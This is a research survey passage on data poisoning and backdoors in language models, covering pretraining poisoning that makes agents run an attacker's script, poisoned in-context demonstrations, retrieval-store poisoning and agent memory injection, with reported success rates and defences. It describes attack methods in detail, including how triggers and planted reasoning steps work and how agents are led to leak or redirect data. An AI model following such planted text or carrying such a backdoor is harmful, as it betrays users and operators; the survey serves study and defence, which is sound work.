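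In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action during pretraining. They wanted an agent with command-line access to a user's computer to download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time without changing the planted command.

They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 short documents. They then turned the models into agents with clean training of three kinds: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on computers at that company. For each test prompt, the researchers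 ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if it produced the malicious command at least once:

| Model size | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note saying that a certain path calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried made-up conversations in which an assistant carries out the command, as Zhang and colleagues had done. With those, the attack's success rate on the largest model was only 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but doesn't correct something the model has learned as a fact.

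With the file path trigger, the attacker also has nothing to do after the model is trained on the poisoned corpus, because the victim supplies the trigger by asking for help with an ordinary file.

The attack was much weaker at lower contamination rates, which Hu and colleagues tested only with the rare string, on the largest model, with one run at each rate. The success rate fell from 20.0% at 0.1% contamination to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents with about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained slightly less text and reliably made their models produce gibberish, but here the model produced the malicious command on only about one prompt in 70, even with 32 attempts at each. It never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor did have some effect.

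None of these researchers sent their planted documents through a crawler and a full set of filters first. The gibberish documents would probably be less effective after that processing, since Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web pages removes that kind of poison. Hu and colleagues' technical notes should be harder to remove because they read like ordinary documentation. Searching the corpus for a planted phrase may also fail, because Bouaziz et al. (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, used less than 0.005% of a model's training tokens to teach it a secret that never appeared in the corpus.

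### Does later training remove the poison?

Souly and colleagues tested whether their language-switching backdoor survives further training by fine-tuning on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia a similar treatment brought it close to zero. This was an easy test for the defender, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. They didn't test whether their gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The study is evidence against the claim that pretraining poison survives fine-tuning, although Hu and colleagues cite it in support of that claim.

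Their own agents provide better evidence that the backdoor survives clean training. With the file path trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low right after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives its tasks. Clean training taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable.

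Results are mixed on whether later training removes backdoors planted during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), further training on clean examples reduced an agent backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not lower these rates further, and they ended at 44% and 55%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, training on clean preference pairs deactivated a backdoor that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests.

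Many of these results make sense if later training removes a planted behaviour mainly when the training data covers that behaviour. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it works against jailbreak backdoors, including the one that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining. Ordinary command-line exercises don't cover a planted rule about one company's file paths, so training an agent on them is unlikely to remove it. Graf and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because their planted brand preferences mostly faded during fine-tuning on general chat and safety data.

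They faded more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size. Fine-tuning experiments have given mixed results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion one. In *PoisonForge* (2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues put 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but the largest model they could afford to train had 4 billion parameters.

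## Are bad examples in a prompt a form of poisoning?

Planted documents change a language model's parameters during training. In-context learning does not change them and relies instead on a few worked examples in the prompt, called demonstrations. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that describes Albert Einstein as German and Isaac Newton as English, then ends with "Thomas Edison was". GPT-4 continues with "American". The prompt contains no instruction to give nationalities, so the model can only have inferred the task from the two examples.

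Whether this deserves to be called learning matters for security, because poisoning is an attack on what a system learns from.

The notation for ordinary training fits quite well. Suppose a prompt contains a set $S$ of film reviews, each marked positive or negative, followed by a new review $x$. Call the model's answer $M(S, x)$. If $S$ stays fixed and $x$ varies, the result is a classifier of film reviews:

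$$f_S(x) = M(S, x)$$

If someone replaces the reviews with news stories labeled by subject, the same model classifies news instead. The demonstrations therefore serve as the dataset $X$, and the model's forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction, serves as the learner $H$. On this view, tampering with the demonstrations counts as tampering with training data.

### Gradient descent without changing the model

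Notation alone doesn't show that anything like training happens during the forward pass. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a simple case in which it does. They studied linear regression, where the learner looks for a weight $W$ that makes $Wx$ close to $y$. Gradient descent starts with some value of $W$ and moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With $N$ examples and a learning rate of $\eta$, one step replaces $W$ with

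$$W + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \,(y_i - W x_i)$$

Suppose there are four demonstrations, all with $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, and that $W$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 1. Each example contributes an update of 2 to the weight, so the average update is 2, and the prediction for a new input of $x = 1$ is 2. If an attacker changes one of the four $y$ values to $-10$, the updates become 2, 2, 2 and $-10$. Their average is $-1$, so the prediction becomes $-1$, even though the new input is the same and the other three demonstrations are still correct.

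A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can produce the same predictions without storing $W$ anywhere. If the weight starts at zero, the prediction after one step is

$$\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This is a sum of the demonstrations' answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Transformers contain attention layers, which compare tokens and add up information from them, weighted by how well they match. Von Oswald and colleagues simplified such a layer by leaving out the softmax, which rescales the weights to add up to one. They wrote down parameters that make the layer's output identical to one step of gradient descent.

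They also trained a layer of this kind from scratch on random regression problems, each with ten demonstrations. Training arrived at the parameters they had written down, apart from a difference in scale. Networks with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, but closely matched a modified version of gradient descent. The match was less close when they put the softmax back. They use "training data" and "in-context data" interchangeably, which is fair for these networks, but they limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression.

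### Do large language models learn this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results from small networks are weak evidence about real language models. The small networks trained only on regression problems laid out as demonstrations, while a language model trains on ordinary text. The parameters that von Oswald and colleagues wrote down would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the parameter matrices to be zero in a layer as wide as those of LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The real model's matrices contain far fewer values near zero.

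Shen and colleagues' most direct evidence against equating in-context learning with gradient descent is that the order of examples in a prompt matters. A gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect it. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations of a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied with the order. They also fine-tuned the model on demonstrations by gradient descent, and this changed its outputs differently from putting the demonstrations in a prompt. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

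Even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which method transformers use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 can perform regression from examples in a prompt, but calls the extent to which such models use gradient descent "a topic of debate".

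Researchers have also studied whether a prompt is equivalent to a change in parameters, whatever method the model uses. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that, in a simplified transformer block, adding context has the same effect on the output as removing the context and adjusting the block's weights. In an even simpler linear case, the adjustment is exactly one gradient step on all the demonstrations. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to more realistic blocks, though they tested it only on simple regression. The equivalence also holds for prompt text other than demonstrations, such as a poem, so it shows that a prompt can have the same effect as a weight change, but not that the change is a form of learning.

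A rival account is that the model mostly uses the demonstrations to identify which of the many tasks it learned in pretraining it should perform. Data from He and colleagues partly support this. Llama2-7B classified 88.6% of film reviews correctly when the demonstrations had correct labels, and 82.1% when the labels were random. A spam filter trained on random labels would be useless, so Llama2 must have got most of what it needed from elsewhere. The demonstrations may have done little more than show that the task was to judge reviews.

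Labels mattered much more when the same model sorted Twitter messages by emotion. Random labels lowered its accuracy from 73.1% to 43.6%. In-context learning therefore seems to combine recognising a task with learning from the labels, in proportions that vary by task. An attacker can't assume a false label will have the same effect as in the regression example.

### Altering the examples but keeping the labels

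ICLPoison, the attack by He and colleagues, changes the text of the examples but not their labels. It targets an application that keeps a pool of examples and picks a few at random for each prompt. The attacker can change part of the pool but doesn't know which model the application uses, how it formats its prompts, how many examples it picks or what users will ask. The attacker is much like an outsider whose mail ends up in a spam filter's training data.

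The attack works on the model's hidden states. Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers for every token, and the lists for the last token of the prompt carry much of what the model has extracted about the task. He and colleagues first checked that these numbers mattered by adding random noise to them. Accuracy fell most when they disturbed every layer. They therefore looked for changes to an example that would do the same thing from outside. If $h_l(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ when the prompt contains example $x$, scaled to a length of 1, the attacker looks for an altered example $x'$ that solves

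$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{l} \; \lVert h_l(x') - h_l(x) \rVert$$

Taking the minimum across layers means that an alteration is scored by how much it disturbs the least affected layer. The attacker may replace up to five words with synonyms, replace up to five characters, or add up to five tokens at the end. An attacker without access to the target model can run the search on an open one.

The results for film reviews, with five demonstrations in each prompt and every example in the pool altered, were as follows:

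| Demonstrations | Llama2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.6% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| Random labels | 82.1% | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| Synonyms | 18.5% | 76.8% | 81.5% |
| Changed characters | 26.8% | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| Added tokens | 20.4% | 74.2% | 82.3% |

Guessing between two labels would give about 50% accuracy, so Llama2's 18.5% means it either reversed many answers or often gave neither label. The two GPT models lost much less accuracy. He and colleagues had to use Llama2 to prepare the examples for the GPT models, and they suggest that those models' size may also have helped.

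An attacker would rarely control the whole pool. When He and colleagues altered only 10% of it, Llama2's accuracy fell by more than 7 percentage points, and at 20% it fell by 15 points. A small share of the pool can have this effect because each prompt draws several examples. If 10% of the pool is bad, the chance that a prompt with five random examples contains at least one bad example is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%.

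He and colleagues defended against the attack by having GPT-4 paraphrase the altered examples. This undid most of the damage when the attack had added tokens, raising Llama2's accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2%. When the attack had substituted synonyms, accuracy recovered only to 52.1%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the changed meaning. Rewriting web pages before pretraining has the same weakness, since a faithful rewrite keeps false claims written in ordinary prose.

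### Triggers in the examples

ICLPoison lowers overall accuracy, which an operator would notice. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes ICLAttack, a prompt backdoor that leaves most answers unchanged. In the paper's film review task, the attacker adds a harmless sentence about having watched a 3D film to the end of some of the negative demonstrations. Every label is correct, but the sentence appears only in demonstrations labelled "negative", and when a favourable review ends with the same sentence, the model usually classifies it as negative.

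The invented words that a spammer could plant in SpamBayes's training data work the same way, because they appear with only one label. Zhao and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion to 180 billion parameters. On Meta's OPT models, the attack succeeded in 95.0% of cases on average across three classification tasks, and accuracy changed little when the trigger was absent.

The position of the trigger made a large difference. In one OPT model, the attack succeeded almost every time with the trigger at the end of the text, but only 36% of the time with it at the beginning and 20% with it in random places. The model had learned a link between the trigger sentence and the label that depended on where the sentence appeared, whereas SpamBayes treats a word the same way wherever it appears in a message.

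In a second version of ICLAttack, the trigger is the wording of the template around each review, such as the phrase that introduces the label. The attacker changes the template's wording in some negative demonstrations and uses the same wording around the user's query. The user then sets off the backdoor without typing anything unusual. However, Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker controls how the application builds its prompts. Someone with that control could often change the application's answers directly, so the backdoor is mainly useful to an attacker who wants the prompt to pass inspection.

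A trigger and a wrong label work well for classification but not for problems that take several steps. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked chain-of-thought prompts, in which each demonstration shows the reasoning that leads to its answer. When they added only a trigger and a wrong answer, the attack succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. They then added a reasoning step too. In arithmetic demonstrations with the trigger, for example, the solution reached the correct result and then multiplied it by 2.1. The extra step gave the model a rule it could apply to a new problem.

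With that addition, the attack succeeded in 76.6% of cases on Llama2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM2 and 97.0% on GPT-4, averaged over six sets of arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. These figures measure whether the planted step took effect. The final answer matched the attacker's target less often, because the models also made ordinary mistakes. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the standard attack on GPT-4 took effect 82.4% of the time but produced the exact target only 47.1%.

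GPT-4 was the best of the four at solving the problems and the easiest to attack. The skill that lets a model follow a correct worked solution also lets it follow a bad one. This finding is about models from 2023, and better reasoning could also help a model notice a step that makes no sense.

Xiang and colleagues tried to break the link by shuffling the reasoning steps in each demonstration. On one set of school-level word problems, this lowered the attack's success on GPT-4 from 97.0% to 37.7%. Without an attack, the shuffling also lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words stopped the attack almost completely but lowered accuracy to 53.5%.

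### How much does each example add?

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, use the account of in-context learning as task recognition to explain why more poisoned demonstrations have a stronger effect. They assume that a poisoned prompt is evidence for two tasks, the genuine one and the backdoor. Let $R$ be the odds in favour of the genuine task after the model has processed $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean demonstrations. In simplified notation,

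$$R \propto R_0 \cdot a^m \cdot b^n$$

where $R_0$ is the odds before any demonstrations. Each poisoned example multiplies the odds by a factor $a$, which is below 1 if the example fits the backdoor better, and each clean example multiplies them by a factor $b$, which is at least 1. Under their assumptions, the attack's chance of success is at most $1/(1+R)$.

Suppose the odds start at 100 to 1 for the genuine task, and each poisoned example divides them by five. Ignoring clean examples, the limit on the attack's success is about 1% with no poisoned examples, 20% with two, 56% with three and 86% with four. The limit rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for triggers in the review text, where success rose quickly and stayed above 90% with more than four poisoned demonstrations. In BadChain, success also generally grew with the share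 of poisoned demonstrations, except on one of the six sets of problems.

Clean examples counteract poisoned ones. If the prompt in this illustration also has five clean examples that each multiply the odds by 1.5, the limit with four poisoned examples drops from 86% to 45%. Ren and colleagues based their defence, ICLShield, on this effect. It adds clean demonstrations to a suspect prompt, choosing ones that resemble the examples already there or that the model answers with high confidence. In tests on 11 open models, it outperformed existing defences by 26% on average.

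Dilution thus seems to work better in a prompt than in pretraining, where Souly and colleagues found that much larger amounts of clean text barely weakened a backdoor. But the formula is only a rough guide. It multiplies the factors, so it ignores order, but the order of demonstrations and the position of a trigger both affect real models. It also assumes that the model keeps treating every new example as evidence about the task, which a model with safety training may not do.

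### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

All these attacks target the task that the demonstrations teach. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models on narrow bad behaviour, such as risky advice, and found that the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Afonin and others later produced the same effect with examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning.

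Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, investigated which feature of such a prompt causes the effect. They gave a model eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as an assistant's answers to a series of questions or as extracts from documents to consult. The wording of the advice was the same in both cases. The model then answered 64 other questions, and a second model judged whether the answers were harmful.

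On a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the demonstrations raised the rate of harmful answers more than the documents did, by 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap was almost as large when the researchers left out every question about money, physical risk, medicine or illegal activity. For instance, the model advised a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their existing social support. Human raters who didn't know which form the model had received found the same gap.

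The question-and-answer layout did not cause the harmful answers, because it had no effect when a label presented the pairs as bad examples or as other people's cases. An instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 68% when the documents were about risky finance, but produced none when they contained sensible advice of the same length. The model needed both harmful material and some reason to treat it as behaviour to continue.

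The two prompts contained the same text, but Gemini generalised from it in one case and merely had it available in the other. A passage in a prompt therefore resembles training data when the model treats it as a pattern to continue, not just because the model processes it.

Not all models show this effect. Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap, about 11 points for finance, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none. Several smaller open models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 demonstrations. On Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model began to refuse, whereas in Ren and colleagues' formula it accumulates steadily.

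Where the effect occurs, it can also be easy to stop. Liu and colleagues tested two prompts that told Gemini to continue the bad advice, one of which included a false claim of authority. Gemini gave harmful answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system prompt marked the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers for each combination of prompt and subject was harmful. They didn't test attacks designed to get around that system prompt.

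### Training data or test input?

The case for calling these attacks poisoning starts from the Berkeley definition, which depends on whether the attacker can influence the data that a learner learns from. The ICLPoison attacker does this by altering examples before knowing what anyone will ask, and the altered examples cause errors on other people's queries. An evasion attacker, by contrast, has to alter the input that the model will get wrong.

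The fact that the model's parameters never change does not settle the question, because some ordinary learners have no fitted parameters. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new input by copying the labels of the most similar ones. It does all its computation at test time, yet slipping mislabelled examples into its store would clearly be poisoning. The prediction formula from the regression example is similar, since it also combines stored answers according to how well their inputs match the new one.

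The argument against calling bad examples poisoning is that the whole prompt, including its demonstrations, is a test input to a model that has already been trained. A BadChain attack on GPT-4 changes neither its training data nor its parameters. Xiang and colleagues point out that defences which clean training data or repair a backdoored model don't help here, because the model has no backdoor. The attacker also uses the same kind of search as in evasion attacks. ICLPoison adjusts text against a fixed model, without solving a training problem as part of the search.

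Bad demonstrations are also easier to fix, because somebody can delete them from the prompt, whereas a developer who finds poison in a pretraining corpus may have to retrain the model. A bad demonstration affects only the answers to prompts that contain it, while planted text in a corpus can affect everyone who uses the model.

Both sides are right about a different learner. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters. Training produces them from the training corpus, and the model then produces a temporary predictor from the demonstrations:

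$$\theta = H(X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_S(x) = M_\theta(S, x)$$

An attacker who can change only $S$ has no influence on $\theta$, so the attack is exploratory with respect to the model, but it is causative with respect to $f_S$, the film review classifier that lasts only as long as the prompt. The Berkeley definition can therefore classify the attack clearly only once we specify which learner we mean.

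Researchers have not agreed on a name for attacks that use bad examples in a prompt. He et al. call their attack data poisoning. Ren et al. list "ICL poisoning" separately from data poisoning and model poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) describes data poisoning as an attack on the training phase, yet includes in-context learning among the stages at which an attacker can poison a language model. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun et al., 2026) uses "test-time poisoning" for BadChain and similar attacks.

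That phrase describes the two learners quite accurately, since the attack comes after the model's training and corrupts what the temporary predictor learns from. But Cong and colleagues had already used it for attacks on image classifiers that update their parameters while in use. An operator has to restore an earlier version of the model after an attack of that kind, but only has to replace the prompt after BadChain. "Poisoned demonstrations" is a better name because it identifies what the attacker changed and what the operator needs to clean.

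### Who writes the demonstrations?

If users write their own demonstrations, an outsider cannot poison them. But the user may be the attacker, for example by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. The user writes both the examples and the final request, and the prompt affects nobody else's conversation. Calling this poisoning adds little, because the prompt is a test input that makes a finished model misbehave.

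The objection that nothing lasts is much weaker in the many applications where the developer writes the demonstrations once and puts them in every prompt. Each prompt disappears after use, but the file containing the demonstrations remains, and a bad example in it affects every user until somebody edits the file. In a popular application, that could affect more people than a poisoned model that few people download. An outsider would normally have to break into the developer's systems to change the file. Xiang and colleagues also mention that a customer may buy a prompt from a freelance prompt writer who has planted a trigger, or an attacker may compromise a tool that formats prompts on their way to the model.

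A freelance prompt writer gains the most from a backdoor, because the customer will probably test the prompt before paying for it. BadChain barely changed GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary questions, so testing would reveal little. A careful reader would be more likely to find the backdoor, since a prompt usually holds only a handful of demonstrations and an unexplained multiplication by 2.1 stands out. Nobody can read a pretraining corpus this carefully. ICLAttack's correctly labelled reviews would be harder to spot, although the repeated sentence might reveal them.

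Outsiders have their best chance of planting a bad example when software picks the demonstrations from a large pool. One such pool, described by He and colleagues, is customer reviews of a particular brand, which anyone may be able to post. Nobody reads each prompt before the model receives it, and the attacker doesn't need access to the application. Liu and colleagues also warn about shared libraries of examples and about records of an assistant's earlier work that software reuses to guide new tasks. A bad answer in such a record can become a demonstration without anyone choosing it, and so can text that an application retrieves from documents or from an agent's saved notes.

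## Is tampering with a document store or an agent's memory training-time or test-time?

Before an application can retrieve text, software has to index its documents. It splits them into short passages, and a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a list too, and the software scores each passage by how well the lists match. If $q$ is the question, $t$ a passage and $e$ the encoder, a common score is

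$$s(q, t) = e(q) \cdot e(t)$$

The software then copies the $k$ passages with the highest scores from the store $D$ into the prompt. Call these passages $R_k(q, D)$. The language model, with parameters $\theta$, produces its answer from the question and the passages together:

$$\text{answer} = M_\theta(q, R_k(q, D))$$

Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds, and a question about who chairs a town's planning committee becomes (0.8, 0.6). The committee's minutes, at (0.7, 0.7), score 0.98. A page about parking fees, at (0.1, 1.0), scores 0.68. If the application retrieves one passage, the model gets the minutes. An outsider can replace the minutes in the prompt by adding a passage that scores 0.99, without changing the question or the model's parameters.

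### A classifier that keeps its training data

The nearest-neighbour classifier already has this structure. Its learner only saves the labelled examples, so $H(D) = D$, and it labels a new input $x$ by a vote among the $k$ saved examples most similar to it:

$$f_D(x) = \text{majority label in } N_k(x, D)$$

Suppose a spam filter of this kind stores 10,000 messages and classifies each new message by a majority vote of its three nearest neighbours. A genuine invoice arrives, and all three of its neighbours are labelled "ham", so the filter lets it through. If an outsider had earlier got two messages into the store that closely resemble the invoice and are labelled "spam", they would outvote the one remaining ham message, and the filter would block the invoice. Those two messages are only 0.02% of the store, but they cast two of the three votes. A message about holiday plans has different neighbours,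 so its classification would stay the same.

Adding those two messages is training, because the classifier learns only from the saved examples. The messages are also input, because the program does nothing with them until it classifies the invoice. Timing therefore doesn't settle which kind of attack this is. Under the Berkeley definition, the attack is causative, because the attacker influenced the data that the classifier learns from.

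A retrieval system replaces the vote with a language model. Tampering with $D$ is therefore causative with respect to the whole question-answering system but exploratory with respect to the language model, whose parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, as they do when demonstrations in a prompt are poisoned. But unlike a vote, which counts every label it receives, a language model may reject a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training, or follow an instruction in the passage.

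### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that a planted text must meet. The software must retrieve it for the chosen question, and it must then steer the model to the attacker's answer. The attacker can't see the store or query the language model, and in the harder version of the attack doesn't know the encoder either. To meet the first condition, the attacker includes the question itself in the text, which makes the text closely resemble the question. To meet the second, the attacker has another language model write a short passage that supports the false answer.

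The researchers used three stores with 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages, and 100 factual questions for each. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages at a time. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system produced the attacker's answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without an attack, it answered 70% to 83% correctly.

They also tried texts that met only one of the conditions. On the smallest store, the results were:

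| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text tuned to match questions | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned only to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| False passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Question plus false passage | 96% | 97% |

Even the false passage alone, which is ordinary disinformation with nothing added to attract the retrieval software, succeeded more than two thirds of the time. A passage that answers a question falsely tends to resemble the question without any added text.

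Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest store. As with the nearest-neighbour filter, that percentage is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty, because a planted text competes only with passages on the same subject. The number of passages the system retrieves matters more. When it retrieved more than the attacker had planted, genuine passages filled the remaining places in the prompt and the attack succeeded less often. Later work has tried to use less planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question, and 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit could make AI agents produce spam fairly consistently.

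Zou and colleagues put their texts into their own copies of the stores, so their success rates don't account for the difficulty of keeping a false edit on Wikipedia or getting a page into a search index. They also knew the questions in advance, but the harder version of the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time when GPT-4 reworded each question before the search. It succeeded 52% to 72% of the time against an agent that searches in several steps.

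Zou and colleagues say that they don't poison the training data of the language model or the encoder, so most defences against poisoning don't apply. This is true of defences that repair a model, but the operator of a document store still has to decide which outsiders' texts to let in, just as the operator of a spam filter has to decide which mail to train it on.

### When an agent writes its own premises

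People usually choose what goes into a document store, whereas an agent writes much of its own memory and can rely in one session on material it saved in the last. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a user preference and forward every later invoice too.

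An attacker may not need to send the victim anything. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents whose users share one memory. After a task, such an agent saves the request along with its own reasoning, and later retrieves similar records as worked examples. Suppose the attacker wants requests about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. The attacker uses the agent like any other customer, asking about patient A and adding a note that A's data is now under B. The agent includes this in its reasoning and saves both the request and the reasoning. The attacker then repeats the request with a shorter and shorter note, while the agent's earlier records supply whatever the note leaves out. Eventually, the memory contains an ordinary-looking request followed by reasoning that switches the patients.

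Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for shopping, medical records and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the intended record, and 76.8% of victims' later queries led the agent to repeat the planted reasoning. With GPT-4o, the success rate ranged from 57% for attacks that switched patients to 99% for attacks that switched products.

The memories in these tests were small. For the shopping and medical agents, the researchers mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones. Increasing the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 reduced the patient attack's success rate from 69% to 31%, but made much less difference in the other two tasks they checked.

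MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate one, the attacker has to take over the victim's account or find another way to reach the victim's memory. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which Dong and colleagues cite as an example of sharing, lets OpenAI use conversations for training. It doesn't place one user's saved memories in another user's prompts.

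False facts can do damage without any planted reasoning. In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) added false memories to two memory systems, A-mem and Mem0, and asked questions about long conversations. With one false memory per question, or roughly 10% of all memories, the systems' F1 scores fell by 40% to 52%. F1 measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer.

In this experiment, retrieving more memories didn't help the defender. Raising $k$ from 10 to 30 on Mem0 improved the F1 score from 23.6 to 25.6 without an attack, but lowered it from 12.0 to 10.2 with one. Zou and colleagues had found that larger values of $k$ weakened their attack. The results probably differ because Piehl and colleagues planted a false memory for every question they asked, so a wider search also retrieved false memories meant for other questions.

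### Harmless when saved, harmful when retrieved

An operator might try to stop these attacks by checking each record before the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on 1,227 cases in which bad records enter memory through a user, a tool or another agent. Some cases use a single, plainly false record. Others split the falsehood among several records that look harmless separately, such as notes that a new server exists, that it is fast and that it has a certain address. The rest use a record that has no effect until a particular task, such as the monthly financial report, comes up.

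Across ten models with no defence, single false records changed the agent's behaviour as the attacker intended in 45% of cases, split records in 52% and dormant records in 77%. Checking records for consistency when they were saved cut these rates to 5%, 23% and 28%, respectively. The check works best on single records because each one contains the whole falsehood. A combination of defences, including one that acts at retrieval, lowered the overall rate to 11%.

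A dormant record works much like a backdoor, with the report as its trigger. But anyone who opens the memory can read the record and delete it. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the retrieved material, 89% to 96% of the corrupted responses became correct.

Finding every bad record can be harder, because an agent may copy one. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues added a malicious instruction to a single tool result, such as the text of a message, and tracked it through later sessions. Sometimes the agent retrieved the instruction, acted on it and saved a new note about what it had done. Deleting the original record would have left that note in place.

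They tested five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's aim in later tasks of the same general kind. They then had another model refine the wording of the instruction to suit each system:

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, original wording | Later tasks affected, refined wording |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% |
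| Letta | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% |

The systems differ because they process text differently before saving or retrieving it. Mem0 often dropped the instruction when it extracted facts from a session. Graphiti nearly always saved the instruction, but it retrieves short statements about how things are related, and these often left the instruction out. Copies became common with the refined wording. In 63% of the sessions in which A-MEM retrieved the poison, it retrieved a later copy, alone or with the original.

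The poison also lasted longer on some systems than on others. In runs of up to 60 sessions that mixed banking, travel and other work, its effect on four systems was weaker more than 30 sessions after the poisoning than in the first ten. On Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks throughout, probably because Letta includes its core memory in every session.

Those runs started with an empty memory. When the researchers first filled it with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack affected at most about 5% of later tasks on any system, and none on Letta. Harmless records weaken the attack because the prompt has room for only a few records, and they can displace the poisoned ones. Even so, in 45% of the Memora runs with a prefilled memory, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task, and a single forwarded invoice may be all the attacker needs.

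### A death from rabies

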